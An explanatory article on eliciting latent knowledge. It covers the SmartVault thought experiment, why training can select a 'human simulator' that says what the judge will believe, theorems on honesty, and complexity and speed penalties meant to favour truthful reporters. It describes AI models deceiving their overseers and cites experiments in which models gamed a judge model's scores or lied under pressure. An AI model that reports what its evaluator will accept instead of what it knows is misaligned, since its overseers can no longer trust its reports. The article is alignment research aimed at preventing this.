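# Training penalties that favour truthful answers over answers that please a judge, and how they fail

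## Why a model can learn to say what its judge will believe

Developers train a machine-learning model to answer questions by having a *judge* score its answers. The judge can be a person, another model or an automatic procedure. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model can earn high scores by giving true answers or by predicting what the judge will believe, and both methods produce the same answers as long as the judge is right. Training penalties for truthfulness are terms that researchers add to the training objective in the hope that the model will report what it has worked out about the world, and not merely what the judge will accept.

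*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its usual form. It sets out the approach of the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. "Latent" knowledge is knowledge that a model uses internally but that does not show in its ordinary output. The report uses a building as its running example.

### The SmartVault

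The SmartVault guards a diamond. Its many sensors and moving parts can work together in sequences far too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner leaves the controls to an AI system. The system's core is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly, without anyone assessing the actions themselves.

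The camera can still show the diamond in place when it is gone. In the simplest version, from the Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. A sequence of actions that lets this happen earns the same rating as one that stops the thief at the door. Even if the thief doesn't think of the trick, the search may find a way to fake the picture on its own.

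The predictor, though, must contain the missing fact in some form. Suppose the thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, and the predictor correctly predicts that the rip will appear on camera. It could hardly do so unless the screen were represented in its *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They don't define knowledge formally, but they consider only cases clear enough that the exact definition doesn't matter, such as when the diamond is gone and the predictor's own forecast depends on its being gone.

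The owner would therefore like to ask the predictor a question, so developers attach a *reporter*, a part or a separate model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers in ordinary language. In the SmartVault, the reporter is a second output on the same network and shares all the computation used to infer what is happening.

Training the reporter requires questions with known answers, and people know the answers only for scenes they understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest using scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault. Such an AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that any viewer would notice. They hope that a reporter trained on these easy scenes will still answer honestly about scenes that no viewer could judge.

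### Two reporters, one question

The report models the predictor as a Bayes net to show how the hope can fail. A Bayes net is a diagram of facts joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. An arrow from one fact to another means that the second depends on the first. Given the values of some facts, such as the opening footage and the planned actions, a calculation called inference gives probabilities for all the others.

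Suppose the predictor and the judge reason with different Bayes nets. The judge's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net may instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point.

The desired reporter is the *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms. When asked "Is the diamond in the room?", it searches the predictor's entries for points in space to find the diamond, checks which of the judge's categories that position falls under, and answers accordingly. It does not use the camera footage in the last steps.

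The main worry is a reporter called the *human simulator*, which works out what the judge would believe and gives that as its answer. It takes only the opening footage, the actions, and the predicted footage from the predictor. It feeds these into a copy of the judge's Bayes net, runs the judge's inference, and reads off the conclusion.

In an easy scene, a thief carries the diamond out in full view. According to the predictor's entries, the diamond is in the thief's bag, so the direct translator answers "No". The predicted footage shows an empty pedestal, so the judge would conclude that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator also answers "No".

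If the thief tapes up the photograph before taking the diamond, the predictor's entries still put the diamond in the bag, and the direct translator still answers "No". But the predicted footage shows a diamond on a pedestal. A judge would see nothing wrong with it, so the human simulator answers "Yes".

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
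| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Thief covers the lens, then takes it | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes |

The top and bottom rows have identical footage, so the human simulator must answer the same way for both. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's page on its contest for solutions, uses such a pair to distinguish the two reporters.

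Christiano and colleagues concede that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but they argue that a predictor could work this way for at least some of its reasoning, and that a training method should not fail just because it does. Throughout, they treat a single *worst-case counterexample* as enough to reject a method. This is a possible predictor, not necessarily a likely one, for which the method would select the wrong reporter. They also doubt that the messiness of real networks would make an honest reporter any easier to train. The standard is severe, and someone who only wants a method that usually works can reasonably ask how often the counterexample would occur.

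### Why the training loss cannot separate them

A model's *loss* is a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels, and training lowers it. A simple version is the share of training questions on which the reporter disagrees with the judge's label. Suppose there are 10,000 easy scenes, all labelled correctly. The direct translator gives the true answer each time, and the human simulator gives the judge's belief. Every label matches both the truth and the judge's belief, so both reporters have a loss of 0. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network to lower the loss, could end at either reporter, and it is not obvious which.

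If the tampering fools the judge in even one of the 10,000 scenes, the tie ends in the human simulator's favour. The human simulator copies the judge's mistake and keeps its loss of 0, while the direct translator gives the right answer and gets a loss of 1 in 10,000. Astral Codex Ten concludes that after one wrong label, only the rule of saying what the questioner thinks is true will fit all the examples.

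The judge's mistakes favour the human simulator only if they are predictable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes that follow a learnable pattern from unpredictable noise. If the judge occasionally hits the wrong key, the honest reporter and the human simulator lose equally. But if a photograph over the camera lens always fools the judge, a model can score higher by predicting what the judge will believe. The paper calls the human simulator an *evaluation simulator*, because the judge may not be human, and proves that feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee an honest model, even if every verdict in training is correct.

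### Better cameras and better judges

The owner could make the judge harder to fool by installing more cameras, pointing them at one another, and paying people to watch closely. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't rely on it. Extra cameras let the judge work out what happened in more scenes, but not in all of them. In the remaining scenes, the human simulator still gives the answer the judge would reach from all the cameras together. The search procedure also still favours plans whose footage looks good, so it can find plans that defeat the new equipment.

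They then improve the labels. Imagine that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. A trusted human operator finds numbers 7, 9 and 42, and tampers with the camera using number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and decides that all is well. If the operator writes the label, the correct answer is "No", and a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong, which favours the direct translator. But a reporter could also simulate a more patient observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. That reporter matches the operator's labels too, and it still fails when the vault's AI exploits some property of transistors that no human understands.

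AI assistants could teach the judge new science, which would move the boundary again. But the reporter could then simulate the best-informed judge that the training budget can produce. That judge might still not know everything the predictor does, because training a network to predict well may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues even consider having people adopt whichever Bayes net makes the best predictions. That net might have no recognisable entry for "diamond", and then people could not use it to write labels about diamonds.

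In all these cases, a reporter that simulates the labelling procedure will match its labels however good the procedure is, while a truthful reporter will match them only where the procedure gets the truth. Better judging reduces the number of cases in which the two reporters differ, which may be enough for a modest system, but it does not by itself make the truthful reporter fit the labels better. A reporter can match the labels by simulation only if it is able to carry the simulation out. Imitating someone who checks a hundred hypotheses takes more computation than imitating a casual viewer, and some of the proposed penalties are designed to make that extra computation a disadvantage.

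### Outside the vault

The same ambiguity arises wherever a judge cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. "Is it correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answer for code the engineer can check, but different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Correct training labels fit both questions, so we cannot tell from them which one the model has learned to answer.

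Language models have already earned rising scores from a judge without getting better at the real task. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to predict what a person would say next in a conversation, with a judge model's scores as the reward. The scores rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 after 1,000 training steps for models that reasoned before answering and about 1.4 for models that did not. Meanwhile, the models assigned much lower probabilities to what people had actually said, and they won none of their comparisons in a blind test with two human annotators. This is a clear case of models learning to please the judge instead of doing the task. It is weaker evidence about the SmartVault, because it does not show that the models internally represented the better reply but gave another.

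Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that the gap between what a model represents and what it says has now been observed in experiments and is no longer just a theoretical worry. They cite earlier work in which a network's activations predicted whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. In their own experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and it could earn reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. The reward depended on how suggestible the imaginary judge was. Some models were trained with an accurate description of the judge's suggestibility in each prompt. When the prompt then described a judge with no suggestibility, these models accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, and the rate rose as the described judge became more lenient. Models trained without descriptions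 stayed at 47.9%.

So a model can adjust its verdict on a sum to suit the judge described to it, which is very nearly what a human simulator does. Harris and colleagues want to use this ability by describing a strict judge to the model after training. But the result is fragile. Only six of nine training runs learned to follow the description, results varied widely between runs, and the test used one-digit sums, where the truth is easy to know.

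### Truthful and honest

"Telling the truth" can mean two things here, and a training method may deliver one without the other. An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it states what the model itself takes to be most probable. Friedl and colleagues write the second condition in terms of the model's own probabilities: an answer *y* is honest if, for every alternative *y′*,

P(*y* | what the model observes) ≥ P(*y′* | what the model observes).

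Their example of the difference is a football referee who has to rule on offside and depends on linesmen whose reports are 99% accurate. The referee rules offside because the linesmen reported it, but this is one of the rare times they are wrong. The ruling is honest but untrue, and nobody in the referee's position could have done better.

The direct translator is honest in this sense because it reports the predictor's best estimate, even when that estimate is wrong. No penalty on the reporter can extract information the predictor lacks. The human simulator is also honest in easy scenes, where the judge's belief matches the predictor's best estimate. It becomes dishonest only in the tampering scene, where the judge's belief and the predictor's estimate differ.

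Rewarding truth is still a sensible way to encourage honesty if the checker is sound. If a referee were paid for every call that video review marked correct, and the review were never wrong, he would do best by always giving his own best guess. But if the review can be wrong, he might do better by guessing the review's verdict.

Test results can also blur the distinction. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first pressured models to make a false statement, then asked them neutral questions on the same matter to find out what they believed. They measured accuracy by whether a model's beliefs matched the facts, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) and less honest (−59.9%). The models date from early 2025 or before, so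 the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show how a model could do better on a factual quiz without becoming more willing to state what it believes.

### What a regulariser adds

If the labels cannot choose between the two reporters, something else in the training objective has to. A *regulariser* is a term added to the training loss to choose between models that fit the data about equally well. In its general form:

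**total loss = answer loss + weight × penalty**

The answer loss still measures disagreement with the judge's labels. The penalty is a number computed from some other property of the reporter or its answers. The developers choose a positive weight, which sets how much a unit of penalty counts relative to a unit of answer loss.

Suppose both reporters have an answer loss of 0, and the penalty is 3 for the direct translator and 5 for the human simulator. With a weight of 0.1, the total losses are 0.3 and 0.5, so the direct translator has the lower loss. Any other positive weight gives the same order as long as the answer losses are equal, but once the labels contain errors, the size of the weight starts to matter. If the penalties were swapped, the same formula would select the human simulator. The penalty must therefore measure a property that the direct translator has less of than the human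 simulator, whatever the predictor looks like inside.

Researchers have based these penalties on very different properties. Some penalties measure the complexity or computing time of answering, and others depend on which of the predictor's internal parts the reporter uses. Others are based on how much information the answers carry, whether they are consistent with one another, or how much they differ from the judge's labels. A more recent kind uses the score of a *lie detector*, a classifier that rates responses for deception.

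## Setting the weight of a penalty, and what training on answers alone cannot guarantee

With perfect labels, a penalty only has to break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. If the judge makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, the penalty has to outweigh the human simulator's better fit to the labels. Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem for each case.

### How the theorems model training

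They draw a model's surroundings as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for the model's answer, and a utility node stands for the score the answer earns in training. An arrow from another node into the decision node means the model has that node's value when it answers.

Their running example is a weather reporter, a model that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Suppose someone asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model may be able to make a good guess. But the developers have no record of sunshine either, so they cannot score the guess against it. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the score.

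Both theorems are about *robustly capable* models, which give the answers with the highest expected score under every change to their environment. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind", while the developers check answers about wind against another station. A robustly capable model stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. Capability therefore depends on how answers are scored. If the score comes from a judge's verdicts, the most capable model is the one that best predicts those verdicts.

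The definition of honesty needs a second diagram, which shows the environment as the model represents it and gives the model's own probabilities. This diagram can be wrong. A football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen take bribes may ignore their correct report and disallow a good goal, but he is still honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a model's honest answers are exactly the true ones if it is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question.

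The definition covers only the model's best guess, not its confidence. A predictor that assigns a 51% chance to the diamond being safe counts as honest if it answers "Yes", even though the owner would want to know there is a 49% chance that it isn't.

### When the judge errs only outside training

Theorem 5.2 assumes a judge who is right in every situation used for training but wrong in at least one other. The proof compares a score for true answers with a score for matching the judge. The same answers maximise both scores during training, but not where the judge errs. Training may therefore produce the human simulator, provided that the training method is "indifferent between robustly capable agents".

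A method is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Friedl and colleagues give an example of a method that is not indifferent. It keeps training until the model reaches a set level of capability, so it favours a model that reaches that level over one that doesn't. This method would not help the SmartVault's owner, because the direct translator and the human simulator both reach the level.

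The theorem shows only that the developers cannot be certain of getting the direct translator, so it would still hold if gradient descent found it 99 times in 100. Because of the words "for all the developers know", the method would still count as indifferent if gradient descent happened to favour honest models but nobody had established this.

A regulariser is meant to remove the indifference. If it gives the direct translator the lower penalty, a method that reliably minimises the total loss will not return the human simulator. Theorem 5.2 therefore does not rule out regularisers, but it does not show that any of them work either, since a penalty that favoured the human simulator would also remove the indifference.

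A penalty calculated only from the answers to the training questions cannot favour either reporter, because both give the same answers. It has to depend on something else, such as how the reporter computes its answers or what answers it gives about scenes that nobody has labelled. Christiano and colleagues had already argued informally that training would need information beyond the reporter's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), similarly advised entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that the loss would probably need a term that depends on the model's structure. It allowed for an exception, most plausibly a way of using AI help in computing the loss to make cheating computationally hard.

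### When the judge errs during training

Theorem 5.1 gives a harsher result. It applies if the judge makes *learnable mistakes*, which means that for some question in some training situation, the judge's most likely verdict differs from the answer most likely to be true, given what the model can see.

Suppose a photograph over the lens fools the judge in 7 scenes out of 10, and the model cannot tell which 7. "Yes" then matches the judge's verdict 7 times in 10 and "No" only 3 times, so "Yes" earns the higher score even though the diamond is gone. If the photograph fooled the judge in only 3 scenes out of 10, the honest answer, "No", would earn the higher score. A low overall error rate is therefore no protection if the judge is usually wrong in even one rare kind of scene that the model can recognise. A stronger model may also recognise more kinds of scene. If the photograph fools the judge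 only in good light, a model that notices the lighting can answer "Yes" in bright scenes and "No" in dim ones.

Under these conditions, every robustly capable model is dishonest. Theorem 5.2 left open the chance that training would find an honest model among the best scorers, but here none of them is honest. A penalty that only breaks ties between the best scorers is therefore useless. To produce an honest model, the penalty must favour it over an available model that agrees with the labels more often.

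Both theorems assume that the developers and the model share the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. In the SmartVault, this would mean that the predictor already had a variable for "where the diamond is", so the reporter would have nothing to translate. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the problem of translation, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something the model has no variable for. This omission matters because many regularisers depend on how much work the translation takes. The theorems show that a guarantee requires a penalty, but they cannot show whether the direct translator would have the lower penalty.

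Theorem 5.1 also requires that the answer does not change the environment in ways that later affect the score. A real reporter could break this condition. If it says "No", the owner may send a guard, and the judge may then see what the guard finds. Another simplification is that the judge may lack information but draws the right conclusions from what is available. Human judges also reason badly, so learnable mistakes are probably more common than this simplification implies.

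### A constructed example with three reporters

These numbers are invented to show how the weight works. Suppose training could produce any of three reporters. The direct translator disagrees with 1% of the labels, because the judge got those labels wrong. The human simulator agrees with all of them. A crude rule always answers "Yes" and disagrees with the 20% of labels that are "No". Each reporter also has a penalty, which could be its computing time. Training picks the reporter with the lowest total of label error plus the weight times the penalty.

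| Reporter | Label error | Cost | Total at weight 0.001 | Total at weight 0.03 | Total at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.01 | 4 | 0.014 | **0.13** | 0.41 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 6 | **0.006** | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Crude rule | 0.20 | 1 | 0.201 | 0.23 | **0.30** |

The direct translator beats the human simulator when 0.01 + 4*w* < 6*w*, so the weight *w* must be above 0.005. It beats the crude rule, which ignores the vault, when 0.01 + 4*w* < 0.20 + *w*, so *w* must also be below about 0.063. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty is too weak to make up for the judge's mistakes, and training selects the human simulator. At 0.1, the penalty is so strong that training selects the crude rule.

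If the direct translator's unweighted penalty rises to 7, no positive weight works, because its penalty is then larger than the human simulator's and it also fits the labels less well. This could happen if the predictor represents the vault in terms so different from human ones that translating them takes a lot of work.

The direct translator can also lose when its penalty is smaller than the human simulator's. At a penalty of 5.9, it needs a weight above 0.1 to beat the human simulator and below about 0.039 to beat the crude rule, so no weight works. The usable range disappears once the penalty reaches 5.75. Judge errors also shrink the range. With the original penalties, the weight must lie between 0.025 and 0.05 if the judge gets 5% of labels wrong, and no usable weight remains at 8%. The direct translator's penalty must therefore be smaller than the human simulator's by a margin that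 depends on how often the judge errs and how well crude rules do.

Developers would not know these numbers in advance. A common way to set a weight is to try several and keep the one whose model does best on labels held back from training. Here that would select a weight below 0.005, because the judge makes the same mistakes on the held-back scenes as on the training scenes, and the human simulator reproduces them. To choose well, the developers need some scenes where they know the truth in a way the judge does not. They could also watch the label error as they raise the weight. It would jump from 0 to 1%, and then to 20%. The first jump would show that training had switched to a different reporter, but not that the new one was honest.

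The right weight also depends on the units used to measure the penalised quantity. If the developers measured the same quantity in units a thousand times smaller, the usable range would run from 0.000005 to about 0.000063. The pseudocode in Christiano and colleagues' appendix sets the weight at 0.1 whether the penalty is the sum of the reporter's squared parameters or its running time, so that value can only be a placeholder.

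The weight of a KL penalty, which limits how far training moves a model's output distribution from a reference model's, needs the same kind of balance. If the weight is too low, the penalty barely restrains the model, and if it is too high, the model learns hardly anything new.

Developers can use more than one weight. Christiano and colleagues write that if they were given a powerful AI with very little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter warned of tampering. In the example, a developer who trained one reporter at each of the three weights would get one direct translator, and its "No" would be enough to stop the plan with the photograph. However, any reporter that wrongly answered "No" would cause a false alarm. The method also fails if training rewards reporters for warning of tampering or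 for differing from one another.

### Making the judge's mistakes rarer

Christiano and colleagues set judge errors aside in the main text of the 2021 report and explain why in an appendix. Training could find the human simulator even with perfect labels, so developers would still need a way to favour the direct translator. Such a method would probably tolerate a few mistakes, as the penalty in the constructed example does. They also thought judge errors looked easier to fix than training's tendency to favour one reporter over the other. They note that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed more worried about errors in the data, at least for sufficiently powerful systems.

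The tolerance for labelling errors may be very small. If the direct translator can be learned from 10,000 labels, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will probably leave no mistakes in the training set. With a billion labels, the rate has to be around one in a billion. Learning from fewer labels would therefore help, but some ways of doing so could favour the human simulator. For example, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may be able to reuse what the predictor has learned about human behaviour easily.

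The simplest proposal from Christiano and colleagues is to stop asking the reporter to match the judge's exact answer. For each answer, the procedure generates an alternative, and the reporter gets a loss of 1 if the judge finds its answer clearly worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. The direct translator is then not penalised for differing from the judge over wording or close calls. However, the judge can rarely be sure that a probability was wrong. If the diamond turns out to be safe, a forecast that gave this a 10% chance was not clearly worse than one that gave it 90%, since unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues suggest estimating the model's probabilities by drawing many samples from it, and do not think the problem is fundamental.

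They would also train an AI critic to point out how the judge might be wrong. The judge could then decline to label a doubtful scene, which does no harm as long as enough clear scenes remain. The critic's task looks fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and the judge's opinion. But a clever critic might be able to persuade a judge to doubt anything, so this proposal relies on other methods to keep the critic honest.

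Finally, developers could look for the few labels that do the most damage. They would take scenes where the two reporters disagree, calculate which training examples push the reporter's answers there towards the human simulator's, and recheck or discard those examples. Developers could then take extreme care over a few labels instead of all of them, but this works only if the harmful labels stand out. If the judge makes the same mistake in thousands of scenes, no single example may have much influence.

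The appendix reports no tests of these ideas. In the constructed example, reducing judge errors from 1% to 0.1% would lower the smallest usable weight from 0.005 to 0.0005, so even partial success would make the weight easier to set. Reducing errors would not help if the direct translator received a larger penalty than the human simulator.

### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues test a proposed penalty with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible predictor and a judge for whom the method might fail. The builder then says what the honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could select instead. The builder can reply that the case is inconsistent, or that training would find the honest reporter after all. If the reply succeeds, the breaker needs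 a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows this. All three conditions would hold if the predictor predicted a convincing fake on the pedestal but the reporter said the real diamond was there. A dispute over whether a diamond with a few replaced atoms is the same diamond would not meet them. Christiano and colleagues also exclude absurd reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary regularisation to prevent them.

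Even so, the standard rejects methods that might work on every network anyone ever builds. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its contest page that the failures "may or may not come up in practice". It lists nine features of possible cases, including a predictor of unlimited size and tampering that no later action can reveal, and asks for methods that work when all nine are present. Developers also cannot use the game to estimate how far a penalty lowers the chance of a dishonest model, because the game counts a method that fails in one case in a million the same as one that nearly always fails.

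The authors mainly reply that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and too little time to find another. Experiments on today's models cannot settle whether this will happen, because the models are too weak to show the problem. The authors also argue that the strict standard speeds up research, because they can test many methods on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment, and because so few ideas survive that the search is narrower.

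This is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to refuse to use a method that has failed the game. Christiano and colleagues' own emergency plan uses several penalties for which they had already found counterexamples. They argue that a known counterexample is useful in practice because developers then know what to measure. The Alignment Research Center also gives people proposing a regulariser advice that is useful outside the contest, which is to work out at least one concrete case that has all the difficult features and confirm that the penalty favours the direct translator there.

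### The 2021 forecast and what followed

Christiano and his co-authors on the 2021 report disagreed about how likely they were to succeed. He put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and gave a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of the problem. He was optimistic partly because several of their penalties now appeared to favour the direct translator in the simplest cases, and finding any loss that did so had at first seemed to be the hard part.

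The contest followed soon after, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. An entry could win without solving the problem if it survived all the known counterexamples and required the breaker to invent a new one. The Alignment Research Center had already awarded $11,000 to four proposals and added counterexamples to its list in response. It still described the problem as unsolved in the worst case.

More than four years after the forecast, Friedl and colleagues presented the problem as open. They offered no solution but hoped their definitions would lead others to propose one. This counts against an early breakthrough, but it doesn't settle Christiano's 50%, because a solution may exist that nobody has found. Only a working method or a proof of impossibility would settle it. Theorem 5.2 is not such a proof, because it covers only training methods that are indifferent between the honest model and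 the human simulator, and a regulariser is meant to remove that indifference.

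## Penalising complex or slow ways of answering

To answer a question about a diamond, a direct translator only has to find the diamond in the predictor's state. A human simulator has to reason as the judge does, which seems like more work. If translation is easier, developers could favour it by penalising the reporter for being complex or slow. Both penalties depend on how the reporter reaches its answers, so the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not cover them.

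### Penalising complexity

A reporter's complexity is, roughly, the length of the shortest full description of it. Nobody can calculate that for a neural network, so developers need a substitute. The pseudocode from Christiano and colleagues adds up the squares of the reporter's parameters, the adjustable numbers θ₁ to θₙ that training sets:

**total loss = answer loss + weight × (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)**

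This penalty, the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, is lower when unneeded parameters are close to zero. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, has much the same effect. Early stopping ends training before the network develops anything elaborate. Christiano and colleagues warn that the sum of squares is probably not the most realistic measure, but they expect one counterexample to defeat essentially all penalties of this kind.

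The argument for the penalty is that a human simulator must contain the judge's whole model of the world, including the judge's concepts and the connections between them, such as what thieves tend to do and what a screen can hide. It also needs instructions for reasoning with this model and for extracting the predicted footage. The direct translator is more like a dictionary. It needs an entry for how "diamond" appears in the predictor's state, but it doesn't need a model of how thieves behave, because the predictor has already computed what this thief did.

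Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for each question. A truthful reporter that answers only "Is the diamond in the room?" needs very few dictionary entries. A human simulator still needs most of the judge's model, because almost anything in the scene could affect what the judge believes. Even one trustworthy single-question reporter would be useful, because developers could then require a general reporter to agree with it.

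All this assumes that the dictionary entries are short. In the easiest case, one neuron in the predictor tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and a penalty on complexity would push the reporter towards reading that neuron. Even then, the predictor might have another neuron that tracks whether people will *think* the diamond is in the room, and reading that one would be just as simple.

A reporter that shares parameters with the predictor can also reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour instead of building its own. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if developers train the two together. They don't make it their main counterexample because preventing it would not be enough, since building a model of the judge from scratch can still be simpler than translating.

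### When the dictionary is longer than the judge's model

The human simulator's complexity depends on the judge's model, which does not grow with the predictor. But the direct translator's complexity depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from the judge's, and that difference has no obvious limit.

Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for recognising which bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator also needs a rule for recognising bodies among molecules. If it represents atoms or physical fields, the translator needs still more rules. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the human simulator, and the penalty selects the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

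Christiano and colleagues give a more exact example set in the Game of Life, a simulated world made of a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead. The predictor uses these rules to track individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They think in terms of objects, such as a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally.

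To find the probability that an object is at a certain place, the direct translator looks up the object's exact pattern of cells. It then adds up the probabilities of all the predictor's histories that contain that pattern at that place. The human simulator converts the predictor's histories into block counts and works out what a person would infer from them.

Suppose the object has five million cells instead of five. The translator must store a pattern a million times as long, unless the pattern is regular enough to compress. The human description, "it moves diagonally, one step at a time", hardly grows. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore the more complex reporter, even though the predictor's rules in this example fit into one sentence.

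Christiano and colleagues concede that their example with layers of physics is not very realistic, and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They are more worried about networks whose concepts don't correspond neatly to human ones, and they think it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing deep learning models. The counterexample shows that a complexity penalty can fail, but it doesn't establish how large a predictor has to be before the penalty fails. For a question whose answer the predictor stores in a simple form, the penalty may still favour the translator.

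### Approaching a strong predictor in small steps

If the translator for a strong predictor is too complex to learn in one go, developers could build up to it. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas submitted versions of this idea to the contest run by the Alignment Research Center, which received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Developers would train a series of predictors, each a little stronger than the last, and a reporter for each one. They would then penalise only the change from one reporter to the next:

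**loss for reporter *k* + 1 = answer loss + weight × complexity of the change from reporter *k***

The series starts with a predictor so simple that direct translation is probably the simplest way to answer questions about it. After that, the proposal relies on the penalty for updating the direct translator being smaller than the penalty for switching to a human simulator. Switching carries at least a fixed penalty at any point in the series, but the penalty for updating is smaller when the next predictor is more like the current one.

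As an invented example, suppose switching to the human simulator carries a penalty of 50 units, and adapting the first translator to the final predictor carries a penalty of 200. If the adaptation happened in a single jump, training would produce the human simulator. But if it happened in ten small steps with a penalty of 20 units each, updating the translator would carry the smaller penalty each time, even though the total would still be 200. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because preserving honesty takes a smaller adjustment than abandoning it.

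The proposal assumes that the predictor's way of representing the world changes gradually. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor might at first track only cells. A stronger one might also calculate where a moving object will go without tracking its cells. There may be no halfway point between these methods.

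The predictor's forecasts can still change smoothly, since it could average the two methods and at first give the new one a weight of only 1%. But the existing translator doesn't work on the new method at all, so an honest reporter needs a complete second translator, however small the weight is. If the second translator would increase the penalty by 200 units and a human simulator would increase it by 50, training will add the simulator. The result is a mixed reporter that translates honestly when the old method holds the answer and simulates the judge when the new one does. If the predictor gradually stops using the old method, the honest part of the reporter becomes useless.

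The predictor might learn to convert objects into cells for its own use, for example if it simulated quiet regions using whole objects and busy regions using cells. The reporter could then adapt to the new method gradually. The Alignment Research Center replies that the counterexample concerns cases where translation is already more complex than either method of prediction. In such cases, the predictor may improve its forecasts more by refining the new method than by learning to convert between the two. This is an additional pessimistic assumption, and nobody has shown how often it would hold. If conversion is easy and useful for prediction, a sequence of reporters could still work.

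### Penalising computing time

Developers could instead penalise the time the reporter takes:

**total loss = answer loss + weight × time taken to answer the question**

In practice, developers would calculate the reporter's running time from the network's design and the input rather than measure it with a clock, because gradient descent needs a quantity it can reduce through small adjustments. The penalty also requires a reporter whose parameters control how long it runs. Many networks do the same amount of arithmetic for every question, and training could not make such a reporter faster.

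The argument for penalising slow answers starts like the one for penalising complex ones. To answer a single question, the human simulator has to run the judge's reasoning over the whole scene, while the direct translator looks up the answer. This argument also seems to fail when the predictor is large. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to read many of them for almost any answer. In the Game of Life, recognising an object made of five million cells means checking all of them, while a person reasoning from block counts has much less to process.

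But the judge's reasoning has no fixed running time. In the earlier example, the operator tampers with the camera using weakness number 9. To match that operator's label, a reporter has to simulate a viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. With a million possible weaknesses, the instruction "check them all" would be just as short, but following it would take 10,000 times as much work.

The direct translator avoids this work because it can reuse the predictor's results. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must already have worked out that the operator was exploiting weakness number 9. A harder puzzle therefore slows the human simulator but leaves the translator's job about the same. A larger predictor also solves more puzzles, so the translator has more results to reuse.

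For this reason, the speed argument is the strongest in this section. A complexity penalty does not give the translator a similar advantage, because a short set of instructions can generate any amount of work. Christiano and colleagues thought the counterexample to the speed penalty left much more hope than the earlier ones, and they could not rule out that some clever set of training questions would make the penalty work.

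### What the training questions would have to be like

Translation loses this advantage if the training questions are easy. If the simulator can work out everything the judge could infer with a modest, fixed amount of computation, translation will again be slower when the predictor is large enough.

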